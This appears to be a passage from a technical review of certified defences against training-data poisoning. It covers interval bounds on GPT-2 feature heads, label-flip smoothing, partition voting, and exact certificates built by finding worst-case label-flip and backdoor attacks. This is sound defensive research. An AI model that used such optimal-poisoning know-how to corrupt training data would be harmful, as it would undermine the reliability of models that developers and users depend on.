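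The researchers used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to turn each of 40,000 IMDb film reviews into a vector of 768 numbers. They then trained a head with one hidden layer of 100 units, about 77,000 weights, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy rose from chance level to nearly 80%. A full training run took about 55 seconds with AGT and 25 without. Each AGT run covers a single poisoning budget, so finding the certified radius of a prediction takes several runs.

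Wicker and colleagues could certify test predictions for poisoning budgets of up to 50 examples, or 0.25% of a batch of 20,000. They measured the share of predictions that provably stay the same, including wrong ones, so the figure is not certified accuracy. There is no original classifier to compare with, as there was for the retinal scans, so the baseline is the 50% a developer would get by guessing instead of training the head.

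The size of GPT-2 had no effect on the difficulty of the proof. Once the feature vectors are stored, AGT works only on the head, so a backbone a thousand times larger would need no more intervals if its vectors had the same length. This holds for attackers who flip labels or who add, remove or replace reviews. The three experiments used small or old backbones, which leaves larger and newer ones untested but doesn't suggest that the method is limited to small or old models against these attackers. A newer language model would probably give better features and a more accurate head without adding computation to the proof.

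As usual with AGT, the guarantees weakened as training went on. Even so, the run lasted 100 steps, with 50 passes through the data in two batches each. Clipping and a steeply falling learning rate limited the growth of the intervals. All three experiments divided the starting rate by 1 + dt, where t counts the updates and d is a constant. With d = 2, as for the film reviews, the rate falls to a third after the first update, and the 100 steps amount to only 3.3 steps at the starting rate. If t counts passes through the data instead, they amount to 5.9. The decay was steeper in the other two experiments, with d = 5 for the retinal scans and d = 10 for the steering angles. In each case the head did most of its learning in the first few steps, before the box had grown much.

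Wicker and colleagues assume that GPT-2's pretraining data were public and separate from the film reviews. That is enough for privacy, since public text needs no protection, but not for poisoning, because anyone can publish text and some of it may have been written to corrupt the model.

### Deeper and smaller heads

The trained part was shallow in all three experiments. In a separate test, Wicker and colleagues trained networks of different depths, with no frozen layers, to predict credit card defaults from about 5.4 million customer records. For each depth, they looked for the smallest batch that let them certify at least 95% of test predictions with a budget of 50. Networks with four layers needed more than a million records per batch. Few fine-tuning datasets contain that many examples in total, so a developer who wants this kind of guarantee has a strong reason to train only one or two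 layers.

Batch size is a restriction even with shallow heads. The three experiments used batches of 6,000 to 20,000 examples, which rules out many specialised tasks with only a few hundred labelled examples. The experiments also had either two classes or a single numerical output, the cases AGT handles best, so a developer who wants to sort images into 100 categories can't tell from them how strong the certificate would be.

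Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 paper repeats the results of all three experiments but adds no larger backbone. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) report new results on frozen features in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, again with privacy as the aim. They turned 20,000 IMDb reviews into vectors with a frozen sentence encoder and kept only the 8 directions in which the vectors vary most. A linear head on these 8 numbers has 18 weights. After training, they added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size of AGT's boxes, so that they could publish the head without revealing much about any one review. Under the less strict of two standard definitions of differential privacy, the noisy head was about as accurate as the original, even with a small privacy budget.

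This training run had 1,000 steps, ten times as many as the GPT-2 experiment, at a high learning rate. Ghitu and Wicker used what they call a contractive form of clipped gradient descent, presumably one that shrinks every weight towards zero at each step. This would multiply the existing interval by a factor smaller than one, so the interval could settle at a fixed width, whereas ordinary AGT intervals would keep growing. If so, changing the training rule may help long runs more than tightening the interval arithmetic, although it also restricts what the head can learn.

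Ghitu and Wicker also tested the method on SST-2, another set of sentences labelled positive or negative. They first adapted the encoder with LoRA, using an established private training method, then applied AGT only to an 18-weight head on the adapted features. LoRA alone did better in most settings, but the combination did better with about 10,000 training sentences. They recommend their method for compact models or for the small trained part of a larger pretrained one, because the noise grows with the number of published weights and the intervals loosen in each non-linear layer.

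They report no certified accuracy under poisoning. But their boxes already cover added, removed and replaced examples, so checking each test prediction over all the weights in a box would turn the privacy result into a poisoning certificate.

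## Flipped labels on fixed features: random smoothing and voting

AGT calculates how much an attacker could change the result of ordinary training. Two older methods, both from 2020, build classifiers that limit the influence of a few labels. Both rely on fixed features and defend against attackers who only flip labels. One averages over randomly flipped labels, and the other splits the labels among many classifiers and takes a vote.

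### Averaging over random flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing, which had previously protected classifiers from small changes to test images, by adding the noise to the training labels instead. For a two-class dataset, their method flips each label at random with probability q, trains a head on the result and classifies the test input. The smoothed classifier is defined by a vote over every possible pattern of flips, with each prediction weighted by the pattern's probability. It predicts class 1 if that class's share of the vote, p, is at least ½, and class 0 otherwise.

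An attacker who flips r labels changes the labels that the noise starts from. But the same noisy labels can arise from the clean dataset and from the poisoned one, only with different probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q) in this case. A general theorem about smoothing guarantees that the majority stays the same as long as the divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down:

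r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

Suppose q = 0.3 and a millionth of the vote goes to class 1, so p = 10⁻⁶. The numerator is −12.43 and the denominator is 2 × 0.4 × log(0.3/0.7) = −0.678. The ratio is 18.3, so flipping up to 18 labels cannot change the prediction. With p = 0.01, the radius would be only 4. Raising q to 0.4 would increase the radius for p = 10⁻⁶ from 18 to 76. However, noisier labels also produce worse heads, whose votes are less one-sided.

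Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which certifies about twice as many flips for the same p but can take a lot of computation to prepare.

### Avoiding thousands of training runs

Estimating p directly would mean training a new classifier for each random pattern of labels. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) calls this "wildly intractable" because a meaningful bound needs thousands of patterns. Large radii need far more patterns. For example, showing with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶ would take about three million training runs with no votes for class 1.

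Fixed features and a least-squares loss avoid the problem. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the training feature vectors, and y the list of labels, each 0 or 1. The least-squares head has an exact formula, and its score for a test feature vector z is

α·y, where α = Z(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹z.

The constant λ keeps the head's weights small. The head predicts class 1 if the score is at least ½. Since α does not depend on the labels, it can be calculated once for every pattern of flips, and flipping label i adds α_i to the score or subtracts it. If training also changed the backbone, Z would depend on the labels and this shortcut would fail.

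Even random sampling turns out to be unnecessary. Under random flips, the score is a sum of independent terms, one per label, and the Chernoff bound limits how often such a sum can fall below ½:

P(α·y′ ≤ ½) ≤ the minimum over t > 0 of e^(t/2) ∏ᵢ E[e^(−tαᵢy′ᵢ)]

Here y′ stands for the noisy labels and E for the average over the noise. Finding the best t is a one-variable minimisation that a computer solves quickly. The bound always holds, so this certificate has no failure probability.

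### How many flips smoothing can certify

The experiment most like ordinary fine-tuning used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Rosenfeld and colleagues pretrained the backbone, an image network, on ImageNet after removing every dog and fish. The smoothed head had a certified accuracy of 80.8% against 25 flipped labels and 51.7% against 100.

They also attacked an ordinary head on a different frozen backbone, choosing the flips separately for each test image. With 25 flips, or 1.4% of the labels, the attack left only 0.5% of the test images correctly classified. No certificate could therefore have guaranteed more than 0.5% accuracy for that head at 25 flips. Freezing a backbone doesn't by itself make the head robust.

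Noise contributed little to the smoothed head's robustness. At the noise level used, q = 0.0001, 84% of the noisy label patterns contain no flips, so the majority prediction is the same as the plain least-squares head's. The robustness more likely came from the loss, the regularisation and the features, and the noise was mainly a device for the proof. By the formula above, certifying 25 flips at this noise level requires p to be below about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to establish by sampling.

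Stronger noise does change the classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried several levels on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images and features from a network trained on the other eight digits. The certified accuracies were:

| Noise level q | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
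| 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

More noise gave better guarantees against large attacks and worse ones against small attacks. The guarantees also depended on the features. For IMDb film reviews, the features were pretrained word vectors averaged over each review, a crude summary of its content. Certified accuracy against 100 flipped labels (0.4% of the labels) was at most 54% at every noise level tested, compared with 50% for guessing.

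### Splitting the labels among voters

Levine and Feizi call their defence against label flips semi-supervised deep partition aggregation, or SS-DPA. It first learns features from all the training images without their labels. For handwritten digits, they trained a network to recognise how far an image had been rotated. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar feature vectors to altered copies of the same image.

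The method then sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them in turn to k parts. Because the sorting ignores labels, flipping a label can't move an image to another part. The method trains one classifier on each part, using the shared features and only that part's labels, and the k classifiers vote on each test image. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

One flip affects one part, and so at most one vote. The worst it can do is move a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The certified radius is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with one adjustment for ties:

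radius = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower index than c and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a handwritten 3, with 61 votes for 3, 25 for 5 and 14 for 8. The lead is 36, so the radius is 18. After 18 label flips, the worst result is a 43–43 tie, which 3 wins because ties go to the lower digit. If the 25 votes had gone to 2 instead, 3 would lose that tie, and the radius would be 17.

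The proof works for any kind of classifier, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models. But the proof assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtain larger radii by calculating how many flips it would take to change each vote.

The radius cannot exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many voters, which leaves each with few labels to learn from. With 3,000 parts, each digit classifier had 20 labels, and the classifiers averaged 57.7% accuracy. Voting raised the accuracy to 93.9%, and the certified accuracy was still 50% at 645 flips, just over 1% of the labels.

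### How much shared features add

Levine and Feizi's general method, DPA, trains a deep network from scratch on each part, without shared features. They ran both methods on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last column shows the budget at which certified accuracy was 50%.

| Method | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
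| DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| SS-DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| SS-DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

DPA's budget counts inserted and deleted images, but the comparison is also fair for label flips because DPA ignored labels when assigning images to parts, so a flip could change only one vote. The best budget was more than 40 times as large with shared features. A linear head on good features can learn from 50 labels, whereas a deep network trained from scratch on 50 images does little better than guessing. Part of the gain comes from the shared features having been learned using all 50,000 images. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn from scratch, shared features raised the best budget only from 509 to 645.

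*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect large gains on difficult tasks. It conjectures that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the voters learn from as few examples as possible. Features that cut the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 50 would then allow about 20 times as many poisoned examples.

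### The inputs have to be trustworthy

Levine and Feizi used an extreme form of voting to tell 1s from 7s. They sorted the training images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each of the 13,007 labels one vote on which cluster was which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The labels were used only to match clusters to digits. Everything else came from the images, which the proof assumes the attacker can't change.

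This proof does not hold if the attacker can alter even one image. SS-DPA learns its features from the training images, so one altered image can change the features that all k classifiers use. It can also move in the sorted order and shift other images into different parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which extends voting to data in which examples are linked, states the general condition that the part an item goes to must not depend on any other item the attacker could change. Sorting by pixel values meets this condition for label flips but not for altered images.

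A backbone pretrained on other data would fix the problem with the features, since changing the fine-tuning images can't affect it. The developer would also have to assign each example to a part by its content alone, as DPA does. Levine and Feizi's proof for DPA works for any training procedure that always gives the same result on the same data, so it would cover heads on a frozen backbone. Half the winning class's lead in votes would then be a certified radius even against inserted and deleted examples.

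Even when the backbone is pretrained separately, the proof for smoothing over labels doesn't cover altered training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their certificate extends to clean-label poisoning, because altering an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label. But flipping a label leaves α unchanged, while altering an image changes Z and therefore the influence of every label. Rose and Oprea cover altered images by also adding noise to the training inputs, but they then can't use the least-squares shortcut and have to train thousands of models.

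### Comparison with AGT on handwritten digits

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with smoothing and SS-DPA, a voting method, on all ten handwritten digits, for an attacker who can only flip labels. AGT certified more than smoothing only for small numbers of flips, and it never did better than SS-DPA. The flip budgets are comparable because AGT used the whole training set as a single batch.

The three methods used different features, however. AGT's 32 features were principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. Sosnin and colleagues copied the other two curves from the original papers, in which smoothing used 30 independent components and voting used the network trained on rotated images. Independent component analysis usually starts from the leading principal components and recombines them, so AGT and smoothing probably used very similar information. Voting had better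 features, which explains some of its lead. But voting also did better than smoothing on CIFAR-10, where both used SimCLR features. Its certified accuracy fell to 50% at 392 flips, compared with 175 for smoothing.

On the ten digits, smoothing's certified accuracy was also low even against a single flipped label, at about 57%. Against 500 flips it was at most 20%, while voting's was still above 50%.

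AGT takes much less computation than voting. Its three training steps took about five seconds in total, although each new budget needs another run. Training 3,000 classifiers at 0.16 minutes each takes eight hours on one graphics processor, or less on several. Sosnin and colleagues also object that a developer must store thousands of models and run them all for every prediction. Storage and prediction are less of a problem with a frozen backbone, because it processes each input once and every head uses the same feature vector. For a backbone with 768 outputs and a task with ten classes, 3,000 linear heads have 23 million weights in total, well below the 86 million in a common image backbone.

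A shortage of labelled data is harder to overcome. If 200 labelled examples are split into 20 parts of ten, voting cannot certify more than 10 flips. Smoothing doesn't divide the data, so it is more practical for a dataset as small as Dogfish.

Smoothing needs a least-squares head and voting needs many heads, whereas AGT can certify an ordinary head. This is an advantage only if the ordinary head is robust. The one that Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked on Dogfish was not, and a developer with such a head would have to change how they train it, whichever certification method they used.

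## Exact certificates for simple classifiers on fixed features

AGT, smoothing and voting can all certify a smaller radius than the true one, so a small certified radius may mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the proof is loose. Two papers from 2026 compute the true worst case. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for label flips, using classifiers so simple that sorting a list finds the best attack. Sosnin and colleagues do it for ordinary gradient descent and several kinds of attack, but only with linear models and at most 320 training examples.

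### Finding the best attack by sorting

ScaLabelCert, the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, applies to kernel classifiers, which label a new input by comparing it with every training example. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let Q_ti be the similarity between the test input t and training example i. The classifier predicts the sign of the score

Σ_i α_i y_i Q_ti,

where training chooses the weights α_i. If the similarity is the dot product of two feature vectors, this is an ordinary linear head with w = Σ_i α_i y_i z_i.

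A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the α_i so as to leave a wide gap between the classes. It minimises

−Σ_i α_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j Q_ij, with every α_i between 0 and C.

The constant C limits how much any one example can count, so a small C means strong regularisation. Flipping one label normally changes many of the α_i at once, which makes the best attack very hard to find. LabelCert, the exact method in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), combines the attack and the SVM's training conditions in one optimisation problem with some integer variables. Such problems are NP-hard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred training examples, while *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* puts it at only 20 to 40 labels.

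ScaLabelCert avoids this difficulty by making C so small that the α_i no longer depend on the labels. The condition is

C · max_i Σ_j |Q_ij| ≤ 1.

In other words, the absolute values of a training example's similarities to the whole training set may sum to at most 1/C. The slope of the SVM's objective as α_i increases is Σ_j α_j y_i y_j Q_ij − 1. Since no α_j exceeds C, the condition ensures that this slope is never positive, whatever the labels. Raising α_i therefore never makes the objective worse, and training raises every α_i to C. This common factor doesn't affect the sign of the score, so it can be dropped, leaving Σ_i y_i Q_ti, a sum of the labels weighted by similarity.

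Each training example now makes a fixed contribution to the prediction. Let a_i be y_i Q_ti, with its sign reversed if the predicted class is −1, so that the contributions add up to a positive number S. Flipping label i turns a_i into −a_i and lowers the sum by 2a_i. The prediction changes once the original a_i of the flipped examples add up to more than S/2. The attacker does best by flipping the labels with the largest a_i first, because no other set of the same size has a larger total.

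Suppose five training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2, for a sum of 11. Flipping the largest reduces the sum to 1, and flipping the two largest reduces it to −7. Changing the prediction takes two flips, so the certified radius is one.

A two-feature version of this example shows how AGT can miss a true guarantee. With dot-product similarity, the SVM with a small C has the same weights, up to a scale factor, as a linear head after one full-batch gradient step from zero on the logistic loss. Suppose both features equal 1 in the test input, and the five training examples contribute (5, 0), (0, 4), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −2) to the two weights. The weights are then 8 and 3, and the score is 11 as before. For one flip, AGT picks the worst example for each weight separately. Flipping the (5, 0) example lowers the first weight to −2, and flipping the (0, 4) example lowers the second weight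 to −5. The lowest score in AGT's box is therefore −7, so AGT can't certify the prediction against one flip. The error comes entirely from combining two flips that an attacker with a budget of one can't make together.

With more than two classes, each class's score is the sum of the similarities of the training examples with its label. For each rival class, ScaLabelCert sorts the examples by how much relabelling each one would narrow the gap between the predicted class and the rival. Relabelling an example with similarity 3 from the predicted class to the rival narrows the gap by 6, while relabelling one from a third class to the rival narrows it by 3. The smallest number of relabellings needed to close the gap with any rival gives the exact radius. ScaLabelCert doesn't have to check that the rival also beats every other class, because if a third class overtakes them both, the prediction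 has already changed.

The method also covers kernel regression, which uses the squared error as its loss and a constant λ to set the strength of regularisation. The similarities Q_ti are then replaced by the entries of

(Q + λI)⁻¹Q_t,

where Q contains the similarities among the training examples and Q_t their similarities to the test input. These numbers don't depend on the labels for any λ, so the certificate is exact without strong regularisation. With dot-product similarity, they are the same as the vector α in the least-squares head that Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed with random label flips. A developer with such a head on a frozen backbone could leave out the noise and find each prediction's exact radius by sorting. On the Dogfish photographs, where the smoothed and plain heads made the same predictions, sorting would give at least the 80.8% that smoothing certified against 25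 flips.

### Very wide networks and real ones

Mohgaonkar and colleagues present ScaLabelCert as a certificate for neural networks. The link is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats two inputs as similar if the same small changes in the weights would raise the network's output on both. Formally,

Q_ij = E[⟨∇f(x_i), ∇f(x_j)⟩],

where f is the network's output, ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights and E is the average over random initial weights. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that these gradients hardly change. In the limit of infinite width, training the network with the SVM's loss gives the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel, and training it with a regularised squared error gives those of kernel regression.

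Real networks have finite width. If the narrowest layer has m units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by an amount of order (ln m)/√m, with high probability. Widening a network from a thousand units to a million reduces (ln m)/√m only from 0.22 to 0.014, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the network. A prediction whose score stays barely above zero under the worst 18 flips might change in the real network under the same flips or fewer. The certificate is therefore at best a good approximation for a finite network, and it could be unsound.

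This matters less for the head that Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. It had one hidden layer and no activation function, so it could compute only linear functions. Its NTK is proportional to the dot product of the feature vectors, apart from a possible constant for the biases. A developer can get the same predictions by training a linear SVM directly on the frozen features, and the certificate is exact for that SVM. With a small C, the SVM adds up the feature vectors of each class and picks the class whose total has the largest dot product with the test vector.

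### Results on CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the same SimCLR features as SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi's voting method. A single SVM trained on all 50,000 labels kept non-trivial certified accuracy with up to 1,000 labels flipped (2%), while SS-DPA certified no predictions beyond 500 flips.

Part of this gap comes from voting itself, because the radius can't exceed half the number of voters, and Levine and Feizi's largest CIFAR-10 ensemble had 1,000 voters. A comparison at 1,000 flips also covers only the most robust predictions, and a developer may care more about typical ones.

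Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared ScaLabelCert with AGT, which they used to certify a linear layer trained on the SimCLR features for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert's certified accuracy was higher at every clipping limit they tried. But AGT certified a head trained by clipped gradient descent, while ScaLabelCert certified a strongly regularised SVM, and the ten classes also put AGT at a disadvantage. A developer who is free to choose the head gets a stronger guarantee from ScaLabelCert, but it remains unknown how far AGT's bounds were from the true robustness of its own head.

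### What strong regularisation costs

The limit on C becomes stricter as the dataset grows, because each example's total similarity has more terms. If 50,000 feature vectors of length 1 have an average similarity of 0.2, the totals are about 10,000, and C can be at most about 0.0001. Lowering C below the limit rescales the score without changing any prediction. The loss in accuracy is therefore the difference between the accuracy of an SVM with C at the limit and that of one with the best possible C.

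Mohgaonkar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on CIFAR-10 to measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping C below the limit. They also tried smaller training sets. They describe accuracy below the limit as competitive with accuracy at larger values of C. They saw no need to run the test on handwritten digits, because the limit with their kernel was on the order of 100, which is already weak regularisation.

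A small C probably reduces accuracy more when the features separate the classes less well. An SVM normally gives no weight to easy examples and concentrates on those near the boundary between classes. With a small C, it gives every example the same weight, so it can't concentrate on difficult cases or discount a feature that varies for reasons unrelated to the class. With SimCLR features on CIFAR-10, the head has little need to do either, and Levine and Feizi's linear classifiers did well there even though each was trained on few labels. Developers who need accurate predictions from weaker features may do better with kernel regression, since they can choose λ freely and still get an exact certificate.

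Regularisation also has a benefit here, because it limits how much a single wrong label can move the decision boundary.

### Counting the flips behind each vote

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tighten the guarantees of voting with EnsembleCert, which drops SS-DPA's assumption that one flip can change any vote. For each classifier in the ensemble, they work out how many flips among its own labels would make it vote for each class. They then find the combination of changed votes that would alter the result with the fewest flips.

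Suppose ten classifiers vote on a photograph, eight for cat and two for dog, and ties go to cat. The attacker has to change four votes, so SS-DPA certifies three flips. If the four cat voters that are easiest to change need 6, 9, 12 and 15 flips, the attack takes 42 flips, so the true radius is 41.

With more classes, a vote that moves from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two, and a change that involves a third class closes it by one. Finding the mix of changes that closes the gap with the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, and it is small enough here to solve exactly. But finding the fewest flips that would make one classifier vote for a particular class is NP-hard, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds on this number. The resulting bounds on the ensemble's radius nearly coincided in the experiments. The calculation took about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 test image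 with 50 classifiers and up to two minutes with 500.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report median radii for strongly regularised kernel regression, with λ = 100 on CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.1 on handwritten digits. The table compares these with Levine and Feizi's published medians for SS-DPA on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Certificate | Number of classifiers | Median radius in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EnsembleCert | 10 | 219 |
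| CIFAR-10 | EnsembleCert | 1,000 | 173 |
| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 1,000 | 392 |
| Digits | EnsembleCert | 12 | 356 |
| Digits | EnsembleCert | 1,200 | 82 |
| Digits | SS-DPA | 1,200 | 485 |

The EnsembleCert medians cover only correctly classified test images, which makes them slightly generous compared with Levine and Feizi's.

In Levine and Feizi's experiments, more voters usually meant larger radii. This also held under weak regularisation, but under strong regularisation more voters meant smaller radii. At λ = 0.01, the median radius on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of voters, and the trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. A few label flips can change the vote of a weakly regularised classifier, so SS-DPA's assumption is nearly true of it, and only more voters can increase the radius. A strongly regularised classifier with many labels is hard to change, and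 dividing its labels among many voters loses that advantage.

For the SVM with a small C, by contrast, the median on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same as the number of classifiers grew, until each classifier had so few labels that one flipped label could change its vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) add in a workshop poster on the same work, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning*, that a single SVM was more robust than any ensemble.

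A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose 1,000 labels each contribute 1 to the correct answer. An attacker needs 501 flips to change the prediction of a single classifier trained on all of them. With ten classifiers of 100 labels each, it takes 51 flips to change a vote and six changed votes to change the ensemble's prediction, or 306 flips. With 100 classifiers of ten labels each, it takes 6 flips to change a vote and 51 changed votes to change the prediction, again 306 flips. Voting reduces the number of flips needed because the attacker can ignore almost half of the labels. SS-DPA would certify only 5 flips for the ten classifiers and 50 for the hundred, so the larger ensemble would look ten times as robust.

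Mohgaonkar and colleagues got a similar result when they used kernel regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. A single classifier still had a certified accuracy of close to 80% at the budget where the best ensemble, which had ten classifiers, reached zero.

EnsembleCert can also use heads trained by gradient descent. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with linear classifiers. For each vote, they raised AGT's budget one flip at a time until AGT could no longer certify it. The combined guarantee was much stronger than SS-DPA's for the same ensemble, and it applies to networks of finite width. However, the repeated AGT runs took so much computation that the team tried only small ensembles.

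### Solving a whole training run at once

Sorting works only when each label has a fixed effect on the score. In ordinary gradient descent, a flipped label changes the weights, which changes the gradients of all the other examples at the next step. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) handle this by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem for a commercial solver.

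Each training example i has a variable s_i, which is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 otherwise. These variables can add up to at most n. If the attacker can change each input by up to ε, the altered input x̃_i must satisfy

x_i − εs_i ≤ x̃_i ≤ x_i + εs_i,

so an example with s_i = 0 stays as it was. The weights after every step are also variables, and the usual update rule connects them:

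w^(t) = w^(t−1) − (η/b) Σ_i ∇L_i.

Here η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and ∇L_i is the gradient for example i, computed from the altered data and the previous weights. Another variable for each test example indicates whether the trained model misclassifies it, and the solver searches for the attack that causes the most errors. For a backdoor attack, the test inputs can also be variables.

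This formulation avoids two things that make AGT's bounds loose: letting the attacker choose again in each batch, and enclosing the possible weights in a box after each step.

The solver needs a loss function that it can represent exactly, such as the squared error or the hinge loss used in SVMs. The hinge loss is zero for any example that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so a variable with the value 0 or 1 can record whether the example still affects training. The logistic loss, the most common choice for training a classifier, has no such exact form and so cannot be used.

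The solver computes lower and upper bounds on the harm an attack can do. Every poisoned dataset it tries is a real attack, so the most harmful one found so far gives a lower bound. Relaxing the problem, for example by letting s_i be a fraction, gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the attack found is provably the most harmful one possible and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a sound certificate.

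All the experiments trained a single linear layer, and each problem had an hour on eight processor threads. Sosnin and colleagues used three datasets:

- **Iris** contains flower measurements. The task was to tell two species apart using 80 training examples and four features. The attacker could replace any 8 of the examples.
- **Diabetes** has 320 training examples with ten features each, and the model predicts how far a patient's disease will progress. The attacker could shift 50 of the target values by up to 0.5 each.
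- **Halfmoons** has 100 training points arranged like those of Two-Moons. The researchers expanded the two coordinates into nine features, and the attacker could flip labels.

Even the Iris problem is large for an exact solver. Four passes in batches of 20 make 16 training steps, so the hinge loss alone needs 320 binary variables. Sosnin and colleagues compared ways to speed up the solver on this problem. Tighter initial limits on the test scores improved the certificate faster but hardly helped the solver find better attacks. A separate search, which retrained the model on many candidate sets of poisoned examples, found strong attacks quickly and greatly shortened the time to a proof.

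On Diabetes, the attacker aimed to keep the training loss as high as possible throughout the run. The best attack altered about 16% of the training examples and made the loss swing up and down, so the model never converged properly.

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove it had found the best attack only for budgets below six flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose 6. The researchers' search can settle budgets of up to about four flips by retraining on every possible choice, so the solver extended the exact results by only about one flip. The solver is more useful when the attacker can change inputs or target values by any amount within a range, because it is impossible to try every change.

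Earlier incomplete methods, such as AGT, had a certified accuracy of 0% on these tasks. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being much smaller than those in earlier work on these methods. One flip among 100 examples is 1% of the data, whereas AGT's best results come from batches of thousands. The models themselves were also fragile. On Halfmoons, a few flips could move the decision boundary a long way and cause many errors, so even an exact certificate could not have been strong.

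### How much of the looseness comes from the proof

For gradient descent, the clearest measurement comes from the 14-step experiment with ten weights described earlier. Besides AGT and the exact solution, Sosnin and colleagues tried several methods in between:

| Method | Total width of the weight intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AGT | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
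| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Tracking the whole run with linear approximations narrowed AGT's intervals by 39%, solving each step exactly narrowed them by 42%, and doing both narrowed them by more than 95%. A faster method that improves only one of the two will therefore probably leave most of the excess width. Analyzing the whole run at once took less time than analyzing it in blocks of five steps, presumably because it starts from known weights, whereas each later block starts from a wide box.

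How much robustness SS-DPA misses depends on the number of voters. With ten voters, it can't certify more than 5 flips, but the median radius of the ten CIFAR-10 classifiers was at least 219, so it misses about 98% of their robustness. With 1,000 voters of 50 labels each, a single flip often does change a vote, as SS-DPA assumes, and the two certificates give nearly the same radius.

At that point the classifiers limit the certificate. EnsembleCert never certifies less than SS-DPA for the same ensemble, yet its median with 1,000 voters was 173 label flips, against Levine and Feizi's 392. Both ensembles used linear classifiers on SimCLR features and the same number of labels per voter, so the difference must come mainly from how each classifier was trained, possibly because a strongly regularised classifier adds up similarities and so tends to favour whichever class has the most examples among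 its 50 labels. The gap was wider on the digits, at 82 flips against 485.

An exact certificate can also give lower certified accuracy than an incomplete one if it applies to a less robust model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* compares its voting method with LabelCert, which is exact, on Cora-ML, a set of scientific papers linked by citations. When the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, certified accuracy was 68.7% for LabelCert and 66.5% for voting, a small difference given that the voting result varied by 17.8 points between runs. At 10%, voting had the higher certified accuracy, 36.2% against 32.6%.

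Sorting gives the exact label-flip radius of a least-squares head on frozen features, so only a different head, better features or more labels can raise a radius that is too small. Developers who instead train a head by gradient descent and certify it with AGT can't yet tell how much of a weak result is due to a loose proof, except on very small problems.

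## Few-shot classification with CLIP

ScaLabelCert gives exact answers, but only for flipped labels. If a classifier only compares distances between feature vectors, a proof can also cover an attacker who replaces training examples with anything. Such a classifier needs only five or ten labelled examples per class, far fewer than AGT. FCert, by Wang and colleagues, compares test images with labelled images. LeFCert, which Lai and colleagues published in October 2025, also compares test images with the class names. It certifies many more predictions than FCert, mainly because an attacker who poisons the examples can't change the names.

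### Comparing distances

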